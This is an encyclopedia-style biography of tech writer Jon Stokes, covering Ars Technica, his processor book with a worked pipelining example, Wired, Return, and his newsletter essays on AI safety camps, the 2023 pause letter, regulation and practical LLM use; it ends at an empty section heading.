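# Jon Stokes: Ars Technica co-founder, writer on AI and co-founder of Symbolic

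## Ars Technica and writing about microprocessors, 1998 to 2008

Jon Stokes is an American technology writer, editor and software developer. In 1998 he co-founded Ars Technica, a technology news site, and over the next ten years he wrote long articles and a book about how microprocessors work. The magazine publisher Condé Nast bought the site in 2008. Stokes stayed with the new owner for a few years, part of that time as an editor at *Wired*. He then moved between engineering and editorial jobs, including chief technology officer, deputy editor of the site The Prepared, and co-founder of Return, a technology publication. New York Encounter, a cultural festival, introduces him on its speaker page *Jon Stokes* as a writer on AI and as co-founder and chief product officer of Symbolic, a company that builds AI tools for publishers.

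### Training and the founding of Ars Technica

Stokes has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Louisiana State University, with a minor in mathematics, and two master's degrees in early Christian history from Harvard Divinity School, according to Big Think's profile *Jon Stokes*. He then studied for a doctorate in the New Testament department of the University of Chicago, where his interests included the Apocalypse of John, Plutarch's *Isis and Osiris* and the uses of technology in the humanities. He also wrote guest posts on religion and politics for The Big Con, a publication of the Campaign for America's Future.

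It is unclear whether Stokes finished his doctorate. Big Think and, in 2006, his book publisher called him a student at Chicago. A later profile, Lessie AI's *Co-Founder & Chief Product Officer / Symbolic.ai*, credits him with a PhD from Chicago, and the speaker directory Eventible, in *Jon Stokes*, also lists a PhD. But in the first-person biography on Eventible, Stokes mentions only that he "went to grad school in the humanities". Since such directories are weak evidence for a degree, it is safer to say only that he studied for one.

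Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, was a graduate student of ancient cultures and religion who worked in Harvard University's IT department and ran a couple of less successful websites about antiquity. Few websites at the time were purely about science and technology, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Ars Technica* (2011), and Fisher sent a mass email to people who might want to contribute to one. Stokes, who had a similar background, worked in the same department and received the email. Some people doubted that the idea would last, others signed on, and the site started in December 1998. Its name comes from Latin and roughly means "art of technology".

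Stokes was therefore a co-founder in a loose sense. Fisher had the idea and invited others to join, and Stokes was one of those who accepted. Within two years the group formed a limited liability company, and by Fisher's account the people who were "most interested and most productive" received a share of the ownership. Stokes's involvement from the start and his part-ownership are undisputed, but sources differ on who else counts as a founder. Columbia Journalism Review includes Eric Bangeman, the managing editor, while the trade publication ClickZ, in *Condé Nast Expands Wired Digital via Acquisitions*, names only Fisher and Stokes. In his own short account on Eventible, Stokes says he sold the site with one "partner", which fits the shorter list.

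The Escapist's *Ars Technica Acquired by Wired.Com Parent Company* quotes a statement in which Fisher recalled the site as a "labor of love" among liberal arts graduate students who had expected to become poor professors. He told Columbia Journalism Review that the staff resembled a religious studies department more than a newsroom, with himself as chair and each member free to write about a field of expertise as he or she saw fit. Stokes's field was processors, and by 2006 his title was Senior CPU Editor.

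### The "Hannibal" articles

Fisher went by "Caesar" on the site and Stokes by "Hannibal". Buderi still used both nicknames ten years later in *Ars Technica Reportedly Bought By Condé Nast for $25 Million*. Most of the site's early news items were brief comments on stories from elsewhere, with a link. The site also regularly ran long features that explained one technical subject in enough detail for a patient reader to follow, and Stokes's processor articles were among these. Slashdot, a site where programmers post and argue about links, sent several of his articles readers who often knew the subject well.

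An article Stokes published in October 1999 examined a long-running dispute between two schools of chip design. A processor can carry out only the instructions on a fixed list, its instruction set. Designers of complex instruction set computers (CISC) included elaborate instructions, such as one that fetches a number from memory, changes it and stores it again. Designers of reduced instruction set computers (RISC) kept the instructions few and simple, so the same job takes three. They relied on the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, to combine them well. By 1999, each school had adopted features of the other. Casey's Slashdot post, *RISC vs. CISC in the post-RISC era*, summarized Stokes's thesis that the processors of the day were not really one or the other, and that the history of the two schools showed why the labels had stopped being useful.

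Several readers objected that Stokes had conflated the instruction set with the circuitry that carries it out. One called the article "at least halfway clueless" on this ground and offered Intel's P6 design as the test case. A P6 chip translates Intel's complex instructions into simple internal ones, so its core looks like RISC. But programmers can write only the complex instructions, so on this view the chip is still CISC. The computer architect John Mashey had argued more generally that RISC describes only instruction sets.

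Stokes answered in a comment signed with both his name and his pen name. He granted that passing over the distinction was "a major omission on my part". He had already corrected the article's account of the early use of parallel execution in Cray's supercomputers after readers wrote to him. He kept his conclusion, however. He said that Mashey's definition rested on a list of features, and that everyone in the debate had a favourite list. He preferred to ask what problems RISC was meant to solve. Newer chips had new features because their designers faced new problems, he argued, and it made little sense to describe those chips with "an old term that signified older answers to older problems".

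The objection weakens the article as Casey summarised it, since a chip can adopt new internal techniques without changing its instruction set. It does not refute the narrower claim that by 1999 a buyer or student could learn little from a chip's label about how the chip reached its speed. Stokes did not pretend to know as much about computer architecture as Mashey did. He wrote as an explainer with a historian's habits, and he relied mainly on historical evidence.

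Another piece compared Motorola's G4, which Apple used, with AMD's Athlon. The Slashdot user heatseeka, in *G4 vs. Athlon Review*, praised the article for going into every detail of both designs and giving credit where it was due. The Slashdot editor who posted the link also praised the way "Hannibal" dissected the chips and explained the background to each. One reader saw little point in the comparison, because the two chips do not run the same software. That is a fair complaint from someone choosing a computer, but it matters less to someone trying to understand design, because two teams that solve the same problem differently show which decisions were open to them.

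Stokes also wrote for beginners. In *Understanding Pipelining and Superscalar Execution*, Zebulon Prime, a computer science student, recommended an introduction that "Hannibal" had built from analogies and diagrams, calling it helpful and "actually kind of funny". In May 2008, the month of the sale to Condé Nast, Stokes returned to RISC and CISC, a technical dispute in 1999 that had become a commercial one in mobile phones. In the passage that eldavojohn quoted in *RISC Vs. CISC In Mobile Computing*, Stokes ends by asking how much the large stock of existing software for Intel-style (x86) chips was worth on a phone, and whether Intel would keep its manufacturing lead over contract chipmakers such as TSMC, which were catching up quickly. On the first question he reported a consensus of "not much" but admitted that he went back and forth himself.

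### *Inside the Machine*

Stokes covers the same subjects in his book *Inside the Machine*, which explains what a microprocessor does and how it does it, in about 300 pages with colour diagrams. No Starch Press, a San Francisco publisher of computer books, released it at the end of 2006, but library catalogues list it as Stokes (2007) because its copyright date is 2007. In its press release, *Co-Founder of ArsTechnica.com Demystifies Microprocessors in New, Four Color Book* (2006), the publisher said the book was for hardware tinkerers, students of science and engineering, and people who work in IT or business.

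Stokes explains computers in general before turning to real products. The first two chapters cover basic computing concepts and how a program runs, including arithmetic, memory access and the instructions that make a program jump from one place to another. The third and fourth introduce pipelined and superscalar execution, two ways of working on several instructions at once. Stokes then describes Intel's Pentium and Pentium Pro, followed by the PowerPC family from Apple, IBM and Motorola. Two chapters compare Intel's Pentium 4 with Motorola's G4e, the first focusing on their design philosophies. The book then covers 64-bit computing and IBM's PowerPC 970, and devotes a chapter to caches, the small fast memories that keep frequently used data close to the processor. It ends with Intel's newest chips at the time, the Pentium M, Core Duo and Core 2 Duo, for which Intel gave Stokes access to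 previously unreleased information.

Pipelining, the subject of the third chapter, shows the kind of idea the book teaches. A processor does several things in turn to complete one instruction. A common teaching model, found in course notes from the University of Virginia, has five steps:

1. Fetch: read the instruction from memory.
2. Decode: work out what it asks for and read the values it needs from the registers, the processor's own small stores.
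3. Execute: do the arithmetic.
4. Memory: read from or write to main memory, if the instruction calls for it.
5. Write back: put the result in a register.

Suppose each step takes 1 nanosecond. A processor that finishes one instruction before it begins the next needs 5 nanoseconds for each, and 500 for a hundred of them. Most of the hardware stands idle most of the time, because the part that fetches has nothing to do while the part that does arithmetic is busy. In a pipeline every part takes up the next instruction as soon as it has passed on the last one. With the instructions labelled A, B, C and so on, the first 6 nanoseconds look like this:

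| Nanosecond | Fetch | Decode | Execute | Memory | Write back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | | | |
| 2 | B | A | | | |
| 3 | C | B | A | | |
| 4 | D | C | B | A | |
| 5 | E | D | C | B | A |
| 6 | F | E | D | C | B |

Instruction A still takes 5 nanoseconds. After that, one instruction finishes every nanosecond, so a hundred instructions take 5 + 99 = 104 nanoseconds instead of 500. With a pipeline of *k* stages, each lasting a time *t*, *n* instructions take (*k* + *n* − 1) × *t*, compared with *n* × *k* × *t* without a pipeline. The pipeline in this example is about 4.8 times faster, and the speedup approaches 5, the number of stages, as the program gets longer. Lawlor, in *Pipelining, Dependencies, and Superscalar Execution*, traces the technique to IBM's Stretch mainframe of the late 1950s and, on the desktop, to Intel's 486. Pipelining is still a basic topic. Jason Patterson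 (2001) lists it first among the topics a programmer should catch up on in *Modern Microprocessors*, a guide he last revised in March 2026.

Real programs fall short of the ideal for a few reasons. One is that instructions depend on each other. B may need the number that A computes, but B is due to read the register in nanosecond 3, and A's result doesn't reach it until nanosecond 5. In the simplest design, B waits until nanosecond 6, and everything behind it waits as well. Designers reduce such stalls by forwarding, or passing a result directly from one instruction to the next instead of through the register. Another reason is that main memory is much slower than the processor, so an instruction that needs data from it can hold up the instructions behind it for far longer than one stage. Caches on the chip reduce these delays.

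Branches, or conditional jumps, cause a different problem. They send the program one way or another depending on a result, such as whether a number is zero. As Charles University's *Advances In Processor Architecture* explains, a pipelined processor has to fetch instructions before the outcome of the jump is available. If the outcome comes at the end of the third stage, a processor that waits for it loses 2 nanoseconds at each branch. With 20 branches among the hundred instructions, the total rises from 104 nanoseconds to 144. Processors usually predict the outcome from past behaviour and carry on; AMD's Hammer processors kept a record of 65,536 jumps to do this. After a wrong prediction, the processor throws away the instructions already in the pipeline and starts again from the right place. If the prediction is right nine times in ten, only two of the 20 branches cause a delay, and the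 total is 108 nanoseconds.

Designers therefore have to choose how long to make a pipeline. Shorter stages allow a faster clock, which looks good in advertisements, but a longer pipeline loses more half-finished work at each wrong prediction. The Pentium 4 had a very long pipeline, which is part of why Stokes's comparison of it with the G4e is instructive. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Superscalar Execution* gives one instruction per clock cycle as the theoretical limit of pipelining alone. To exceed that limit, designers in the 1990s built chips that start several instructions in the same cycle, which Stokes covers in his fourth chapter.

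The reviews selected by the publisher are all favourable, as is usual, and one of the warmest is by a technical account manager at Intel, whose chips get the most attention in the book. A more useful review appeared on Slashdot in March 2007, where Paul Chisholm, a software developer with 25 years' experience, gave *Inside the Machine* 8 out of 10. Chisholm liked the diagrams, the way Stokes introduces one concept at a time, and the history of how one chip's strengths became its successor's weaknesses. The book also reinforced for him that a chip's architecture determines whether a program will run on it, while its microarchitecture, or internal design, determines how fast the program runs. Stokes had conceded passing over much the same distinction in 1999.

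Chisholm complains that caching, a large source of speed, does not get its own chapter until Chapter 11, that the book has no glossary, and that Stokes too often promises to define something later. Chisholm also objects that AMD and its products hardly appear. In the discussion below the review, a user named Caesar, evidently Fisher, replied that AMD had not readily shared technical documents, so the book's coverage depended partly on how willing manufacturers were to help.

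The more serious gap was multiprocessing, which got only four pages when Intel was already selling chips with two and four cores, each in effect a separate processor. Stokes declined to discuss how caches behave when several cores share data, which Chisholm thought programmers needed explained at this level. He judged that Stokes had come "pretty close" to an accessible version of the standard textbooks by John Hennessy and David Patterson. Another reader pointed out that Stokes recommends his book as preparation for those texts, a more modest aim that the book seems to have met. One buyer complained that Stokes used about a third of each page to announce what was coming, repeat what he had already said or explain why a topic had to wait.

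### The sale to Condé Nast

In May 2008 Condé Nast bought Ars Technica and placed it in Wired Digital, which also held Wired.com and the link-sharing site Reddit. Sarah Chubb, who ran the publisher's digital division, told ClickZ that *Wired* covered how technology changes the world and popular culture, while Ars Technica was for "much more hardcore tech enthusiasts". Together they would give advertisers a larger audience of educated, well-paid men. Ars Technica had 1.5 million visitors a month according to the measurement firm ComScore, 3 million according to the site's own page, and about 4.5 million according to its internal data.

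Condé Nast did not disclose the terms. The price is usually given as $25 million, but accounts differ on what that covered. One account says it covered three sites: Ars Technica, the web developers' tutorial site Webmonkey and HotWired, an early web magazine that Condé Nast planned to revive. In that case, Ars Technica itself sold for less than $25 million. Others give the figure as the price of Ars Technica alone. Buderi did so citing the technology site TechCrunch, which had broken the story. Ali, in *CondeNast Buys Tech News Site Arstechnica*, gave about the same amount and had confirmed the news with his own sources. Fisher told Columbia Journalism Review that the sale had made him "independently wealthy", but gave no numbers. None of these reports gives Stokes's share.

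Fisher said several buyers had shown interest and that the team chose Condé Nast because it seemed least likely to "turn us into Wired". He stayed on as editor, and Stokes and a staff of roughly eight moved to the new owner with him. In 2011 Fisher described Condé Nast as "hands off" and said the site relied on it only for advertising sales and lawyers. Stokes was still deputy editor in June 2011.

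## Wired, software work and Return, 2008 to 2022

### *Wired* and Cloudline

After the sale, Stokes worked for Condé Nast "for a few years", by his own account in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*. He was first deputy editor of Ars Technica and then moved to *Wired*. It is unclear when he left. YesPress' *The Many Lives of Jon Stokes*, an unsigned profile, puts him at *Wired* until 2015, but that would make seven years with Condé Nast, longer than "a few years" suggests. There is better evidence that he worked at *Wired*. Stokes calls himself a "former Wired editor" in an undated profile on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and Lessie lists his title as "Cloudline Editor".

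Cloudline was a section of *Wired*'s website about cloud computing, in which businesses rent computing power and storage over the internet instead of running their own machines. It was running by March 2012, when upon2020's *My Take on Personal Cloud Computing* (2012) linked to a Cloudline post by the technology writer Jon Udell. The post was about the "personal cloud", which upon2020 took to mean a place online where individuals, not only large companies, control their own data and dealings with others.

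Most of Cloudline was more commercial than that. The July 12 front page in Wired (2012) mixes short comments on other outlets' news with articles by people in the industry. Microsoft had just announced tools that would let hosting companies sell cloud services under their own brands, which Cloudline interpreted as an attack on both VMware and Amazon. Another item reported the research firm Gartner's forecast that spending on public cloud services would rise from $91 billion to $109 billion in a year. One contributor warned that any developer with a credit card could now rent a server for work without their employer knowing. Another, Jack Newton, argued that web-based software let freelancers and small firms compete with large ones. Newton ran Clio, which sells such software to lawyers, so he had a commercial interest in that view.

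Several of the July items are about outages. On June 29 a power failure had knocked out part of Amazon's cloud service in Ashburn, Virginia, taking down Instagram, Pinterest and Netflix. Amazon advised customers to guard against this by running their software in more than one "availability zone", a group of data centres with its own power supply. A zone that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If two such zones fail independently, both are down only one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year.

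But Whatsyourprice.com, a dating site, had used two zones as advised, and it still received nearly a thousand complaints and left Amazon. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had also spread its service across zones and had no downtime. The half-minute figure assumes that one fault never hits both zones and that the software switches cleanly from one to the other. A customer may not find out whether either assumption is true until the power fails. Cloudline asked its readers whether it was reasonable to expect no outages.

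The front page names no editor, so it is unclear whether Stokes was still in charge that July. The cloud was a natural next subject for someone who had spent ten years on processors, but Cloudline was for a different audience, people who buy computing, and had far less about how the machines work than "Hannibal" had written.

### Programming

Stokes then turned from editing to software. When he wrote his Hacker News profile, he was programming in Ruby, a language popular for websites, at the consultancy Collective Idea. He was also building stretched.io, part of a larger project to help shoppers search for products online, but said there was "not a lot there yet for the public to play with".

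He later rose to chief technology officer (CTO). New York Encounter introduces him as a software engineer and "former CTO" but does not name the company. Unusually for a technology journalist, Stokes had several years' experience building software by the time he began to write regularly about AI.

### The Prepared and the AR-15

Stokes also continued to work as an editor, on quite different subjects. Eventible lists him as deputy editor of The Prepared, a site about preparing for emergencies, and as a speaker at Consensus 2022, a cryptocurrency conference. Bottom Line's *John Ramey* calls The Prepared a "rational-prepping blog". Its founder, Ramey, was a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had advised the Obama White House and helped set up the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In a social media biography that upcarta reproduces, Stokes also links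 to Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group, but gives himself no title there.

His best-known piece on guns is older than either connection. In February 2013, two months after a gunman killed 26 people at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, *Wired*'s national security blog, Danger Room, published his article "The AR-15 Is More Than a Gun. It's a Gadget." The AR-15 is the civilian version of the rifle that American soldiers carried in Vietnam. TV-PressPass reposted the article's opening on a Canadian gun forum under the same title. In it, Stokes is in the desert outside Las Vegas with professional gun reporters, in record cold, about to fire an AR-15 for the first time. He had grown up with guns and owned a small target pistol, but had fired a rifle perhaps twice in five years. He flinched, and his first shot went wide.

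Stokes wanted to explain why so many people buy the AR-15. Motherboard's *The Wild Crazy World of AR-15 Modification* reported that civilians owned about five million of them and cited "hackability" as part of his explanation. The rifle separates into two halves. The lower half holds the trigger and magazine, and its frame is the only part that federal law treats as the firearm. The upper half holds the barrel and bolt. An owner can push out two pins and swap the upper half for one with a different barrel length or calibre, and many companies sell stocks, grips and sights that fit. The rifle therefore appeals to the kind of person who builds a PC from parts. Motherboard compared the enthusiasm to earlier crazes for hot rods, high-end stereos and fixed-gear bicycles.

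The obvious objection to "gadget" is that it ignores what the rifle was designed to do. Talking Points Memo's *American Rifle AR 15 Biography* covers the military trials of the early 1960s and quotes a report on a June 1962 ambush in which South Vietnamese Rangers killed Viet Cong guerrillas with the new rifle. The report describes the wounds in gruesome detail. Talking Points Memo is sceptical about the source because the Pentagon already wanted the rifle, and both the military and Colt, the manufacturer, exaggerated its merits. It still concludes that very fast bullets and a high rate of fire made the weapon "a splendid killing machine", and that light recoil and a simple design made it easy to learn.

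The bullet's speed and the light recoil carry over to the civilian AR-15s sold in shops, but the military rate of fire doesn't, because the civilian rifle fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Light recoil is a large part of what makes the rifle pleasant for a novice like Stokes, and it helps a murderer just as much. Stokes is largely explaining why people want the rifle, while his critics are largely asking whether people should be allowed to have it, so a good answer to his question doesn't settle theirs.

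But it does matter for how a law is written. The federal ban of 1994 to 2004 covered semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two features from a list, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling much the same rifle. If the AR-15 attracts owners because they can change almost everything on it, banning particular parts will not achieve much. Supporters of gun rights can take that as a reason not to restrict the rifle, while supporters of gun control can as easily take it as a reason to regulate the lower receiver or all semi-automatic rifles.

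Stokes later defended the rifle more directly in an essay called "Why I 'Need' An AR-15". In Gun Culture 2.0's *Words Mean Things* (2021), the sociologist David Yamane recalls reposting the essay in 2019 on a blog for people curious about guns. He writes that after every mass shooting with such a rifle, he hears that AR-15s are "weapons of war that have no business in civilian hands".

### Return

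Return was a magazine about the business and culture of the technology industry. Blaze Media, its later owner, said it also promoted "healthy habits in the digital age". James Poulos, a writer with a doctorate in government, started it after publishing his book *Human Forever* in 2021. Other Life's *Human Forever with James Poulos*, the notes to a podcast interview, calls the magazine his "latest project". In the interview, Poulos talked about humanism, the importance of human memory, Bitcoin, and his reasons for rejecting accelerationism, the belief that technological change should go faster. He also discussed a merger of "Big Tech and Woke Capital" into what the notes call an "atheist cyborg theocracy".

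Stokes was probably not a co-founder of Return, though some accounts describe him as one. Blaze Media and the Foundation for American Innovation's *James Poulos* (2026) name only Poulos as founder. Lessie dates Stokes's time there from October 2022 to June 2023. Its list of his jobs seems to run backwards from Symbolic to Ars Technica, and the entry that best fits those months is "Editor". YesPress has "web editor". Neither profile is reliable on its own, but they agree with each other and with Blaze Media, so "editor" is the safer description.

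Stokes wrote about AI throughout the spring of 2023, and RealClearBooks lists four of his essays. It quotes the opening of one from May, in which Stokes responds to an article on AI risks by Jon Askonas and the economist Samuel Hammond. He calls the article "a sensible counter to some of the AI doomer alarmism" and introduces Askonas as a "RETURN contributor", which links at least this essay to the magazine. An essay from April opens with the horror fiction Stokes had been reading the previous October.

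Return belonged to New Founding, which MediaPost's *Blaze Media Acquires 'Return' And 'Align'* describes as a venture firm and talent network with a conservative orientation. New Founding sold Return and a lifestyle publication called Align to Blaze Media, a conservative media company. Neither company disclosed the price. Nate Fischer, New Founding's chief executive, said the deal showed the growing importance of "aligned business and technology for the right". Matthew Peterson, who had developed both titles at New Founding, became editor in chief of Blaze Media, and Poulos stayed on as Return's editorial director. The announcement does not mention Stokes.

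Blaze Media later launched a print magazine, Frontier, also under Poulos. His byline on *Announcing Frontier Magazine* still gives his title at Return, but by May 2026 his biography at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, listed Frontier as the publication he directs and Return only as one he founded.

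## The newsletter and his public views on AI

Stokes was writing about AI before his months at Return. The directory Reletter lists 94 issues of his newsletter, jonstokes.com, and says it covers "AI/ML, crypto, speech, power". YesPress says the newsletter has more than 13,000 subscribers and started in 2022, but Stokes says it started in 2021, and he has referred readers to posts from that year. Upcarta lists an introduction to machine learning from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

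A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt. Its context is the text available to it when it responds, including instructions, documents and earlier exchanges. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds those abilities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

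### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest LLM, for at least six months. Stokes had been drafting an "ethnography" of the AI safety debate and reworked it around the letter. He published it as *AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview* (2023).

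His technical objection was that nobody could say what "more powerful" meant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, was no longer a simple measure of capability. GPT-4 had improved through many small changes to its data, training and fine-tuning. OpenAI was still learning the combined effect of those changes and had asked the public to help write tests. Stokes compared the letter to a demand that carmakers stop making faster cars until someone works out what speed is. He argued that research on measuring and explaining models also helps people improve them, so it could not safely continue during a pause. In a thread summarizing the essay, he concluded that the only coherent choices were to pause all AI development or none of it.

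That conclusion is too strong. A rule can use a rough proxy, as motor racing limits engine size without a complete theory of speed. The letter suggested one, computing power, when it called for tracking of "large pools of computational capability". Stokes replies that developers can make progress without more computing power, which shows that some progress would continue during a pause, but not that the pause would have no effect.

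He has a better argument about uneven enforcement. If one region banned larger training runs and another didn't, researchers under the ban would look for ways to get more out of small models, and their discoveries would spread to the region that still allowed large ones. Developers there would apply those discoveries to large models, and capability would jump, which is close to the "fast take-off" that supporters of a pause fear most. If that is right, a partial pause could be worse than none.

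Stokes later corrected part of the essay. He had been puzzled that Altman called GPT-4's performance both predictable and hard to characterise. About 20 minutes after publishing, he found the answer in OpenAI's technical report. The company had predicted some of the model's results from versions trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it did have a partial measure of progress. Stokes also thought GPT-4 was probably smaller than its predecessor. Press reports later that year put it at roughly ten times the size of GPT-3, though OpenAI did not confirm a figure.

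The same dispute returned in October 2025, when another open letter called for a halt to superintelligence development. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected to the lack of detail on how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Stokes did not consider that defence in 2023. He treated the earlier letter as a draft rule, and it does badly by that standard.

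### The camps

In the second half of the essay, Stokes sorts the people arguing about AI into camps. He calls AI safety a "scissor", an issue that splits a group into strong supporters and strong opponents. He thinks it is an odd scissor because people must first imagine an AGI and then decide whether it is a friend or an enemy. He calls the first three camps in the table "AI Safetyists".

| Camp | What they think, according to Stokes | People he names | His response |
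|---|---|---|---|
| Language police | LLMs will produce offensive text, disinformation and phishing | Gary Marcus | The worries are petty or overblown |
| Chernobylists | Someone will connect a poorly understood model to a critical system and kill many people | David Chapman, himself | This is the real danger |
| X-riskers | The arrival of AGI means doom | Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Sci-fi nonsense" |
| Boomers | AI is one more weapon of the other side in the culture war, whether capitalist or "woke" | None | They have not yet looked at the issue itself |
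| Intelligence Deniers | "Intelligence" is a racist construct and AI is mostly a scam | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Better models will push them to the fringe |

Stokes is both a Chernobylist and an accelerationist, an unusual combination. As a Chernobylist, he expects either a spectacular industrial accident or a slow one, such as a medical LLM that mishandles certain drug interactions without anyone noticing. Chapman, a writer on philosophy and AI, shares this worry and wants to slow development down, while Stokes wants to keep building and use AI to limit the damage. He puts off arguing for this, which leaves a gap in the essay because the choice between the two policies matters more than the names of the camps.

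He is most critical of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. He proposes "Stokes's Law", that such a comparison becomes more likely the longer an online discussion of AI safety goes on. In an imagined exchange, an x-risker warns that a chatbot has given out instructions for robbing a bank and that a better one will explain how to make bombs. Stokes answers that the bank instructions don't work, and asks why, if they are only imagining godlike AIs, they shouldn't imagine one that loves humanity. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats doom as certain, but a weaker one to someone who thinks good and terrible outcomes are both possible and wants to improve the odds.

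X-riskers made much the same complaint on the day he published. Stokes added an update conceding that "certain, instant doom" was an extreme position, and that many x-riskers see only a significant chance of disaster, large enough to justify slowing down. One reader agreed that AI Chernobyls were almost certain but saw no conflict with the larger worry. The reader wrote that an AI takeover would be at least a million Chernobyls, so the risk is extremely serious unless it can obviously be dismissed. Anthropic's later concerns support the reader's view that the two worries are compatible. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the company shared the Chernobylists' fear, worrying that its Mythos model could defeat cybersecurity, as well as the x-riskers' fear that advanced systems could escape human control.

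The section on the Intelligence Deniers is the weakest. Stokes credits Gebru, a computer scientist, with raising important issues in AI ethics, but he mostly parodies the group's beliefs and attributes their objections to temperament and politics. Bender, a linguist, has an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. In passages that Religion News Service quotes, she and Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign statements about AI risk are sincere, but write that for others, including Musk and Altman, the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Evidence on funding could support or undermine this claim, but improvements in AI models would not disprove it. The claim doesn't fully answer concerns about the risk, since someone who profits from a warning may still be right.

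Chapman, who is in the camp that the essay treats most favorably, called it an "excellent survey of positions" in a tweet recorded by upcarta. Stokes correctly predicted in the essay that AI safety would not follow the existing lines of the culture war. Justen later noted in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

His other, bolder forecast was that everyone would end up in one of two groups. The "Butlerians", named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, would want to slow or stop AI, and the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, would want to speed it up. Stokes placed himself in the second group and thought it was outnumbered. This division leaves out some of the most influential people in the field. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that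 AI posed a risk of extinction, while continuing to develop it.

### Rules for AI

In June 2023 Stokes turned from the letter to regulation. RealClearBooks' *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023) reproduces the opening of his essay, in which he makes two predictions and calls both certain. He predicts that governments will regulate AI because it is powerful, and that the first rules will do more harm than good because AI is new and the rules will be "fighting the last war." He still saw an opportunity for the people then building and writing about AI to set the terms of a debate that would last for generations. Stokes, a former student of the New Testament, said he would rather have written about a new discipline that would deal with how texts are generated, to accompany hermeneutics, the theory of how to interpret them.

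The first prediction came true quickly, and the European Union's AI Act gives some support to the second. The European Commission's original draft, proposed in 2021, was written for earlier technology. Its obligations depended mainly on what a system was used for, such as hiring or policing. An LLM has no single use, so after ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to add a separate set of rules for general-purpose models.

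The added rules offer a way to test what Stokes had said in March about measuring power. Lawmakers did find a number they could write down, since the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But from late 2024 developers got large gains from "reasoning" models, which use more computation on each answer, and the training threshold does not count that computation. Stokes was right that the measure would miss things, though lawmakers had partly allowed for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold too.

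In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a similar threshold to require reports from developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Rules there were less inevitable than Stokes thought, or at least easier to undo. An opinion piece in Fortune (May 2026) argued that testing before release should be only a baseline, and that regulators should continuously assess how AI behaves in the real world. Stokes had made a related observation about GPT-4, that OpenAI's testing was only the first stage and the public was doing the next by using the model.

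None of this shows that the early rules were a net harm to humanity, which Stokes also called certain. Showing that would require comparing the harm the rules did with any accidents they prevented, and nobody could have known the answer in June 2023.

### Working with LLMs

The front page of Stokes's newsletter lists no posts between a guest post on June 30, 2023, and his return on April 5, 2025. By then he was building AI software for newsrooms at Symbolic, and most of his new posts were practical. In the subtitle of the first, he called flight simulators and Turing tests "cool" but added that "some of us have real work to do". In another, he defended Cluely, a start-up whose software secretly feeds its users answers during interviews and meetings, arguing that cheating is sometimes good.

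His main advice is about context. YesPress quotes him as saying that an LLM's output becomes more valuable as its context gets better, and that "the scaling function is sigmoid". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. The standard version is

value = 1 / (1 + e^(−q)),

where *q* is the quality of the context, with zero as the midpoint. Raising *q* from −4 to −2 lifts the value from 0.02 to 0.12. The same improvement in the middle, from −1 to 1, lifts it from 0.27 to 0.73, and from 2 to 4 it adds only about 0.10 again. A user who adds one helpful document to a hopeless prompt may therefore see little change and give up too early, while someone polishing a good prompt may be wasting time. Context has no natural unit of quality, so this is a rule of thumb and not a measurement.

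Giving a model more text doesn't always help, and an irrelevant document can make its output worse. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, performed less reliably as the input grew, even on simple tasks. The models are old by now, but the finding fits Stokes's emphasis on quality.

Stokes also recommends working in small pieces. "All generative AI outputs are just demos, but some demos are useful," he writes, and he describes real work with AI as cycling quickly through many tiny demos. He compares the process to a roguelike, a video game in which a player whose character dies keeps little except what they have learned and starts again in a new, randomly generated dungeon. By June 2025 he had spent "many hundreds of dollars" this way on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had collected requirements documents, work plans and "revisions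 of revisions".

Suppose a programmer wants a newsletter site to export its list of subscribers as a spreadsheet. In this style of work, the job might go as follows:

1. The programmer describes the feature and asks for a one-page requirements document. The draft forgets to exclude people who have unsubscribed, so the programmer corrects it.
2. In a new session, the programmer supplies only the corrected page and the two relevant files of code, and asks for a plan in small steps.
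3. In another new session, the agent carries out the first step, and the programmer tests the result on ten subscribers, two of whom have left. The file should have eight rows.
4. If it has ten, the programmer throws the session away, makes the requirement clearer and starts again.

The documents survive each restart, as the player's knowledge does in the game. Arguing with the agent in the same session would leave both the wrong code and the argument in its context. The method takes time because someone has to read every document, and it works best when results are easy to check. Stokes found this harder than it sounds. His June post on Claude Code is subtitled "Claude and I drifted apart, and it turns out it was my fault."

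### The limits of reasoning

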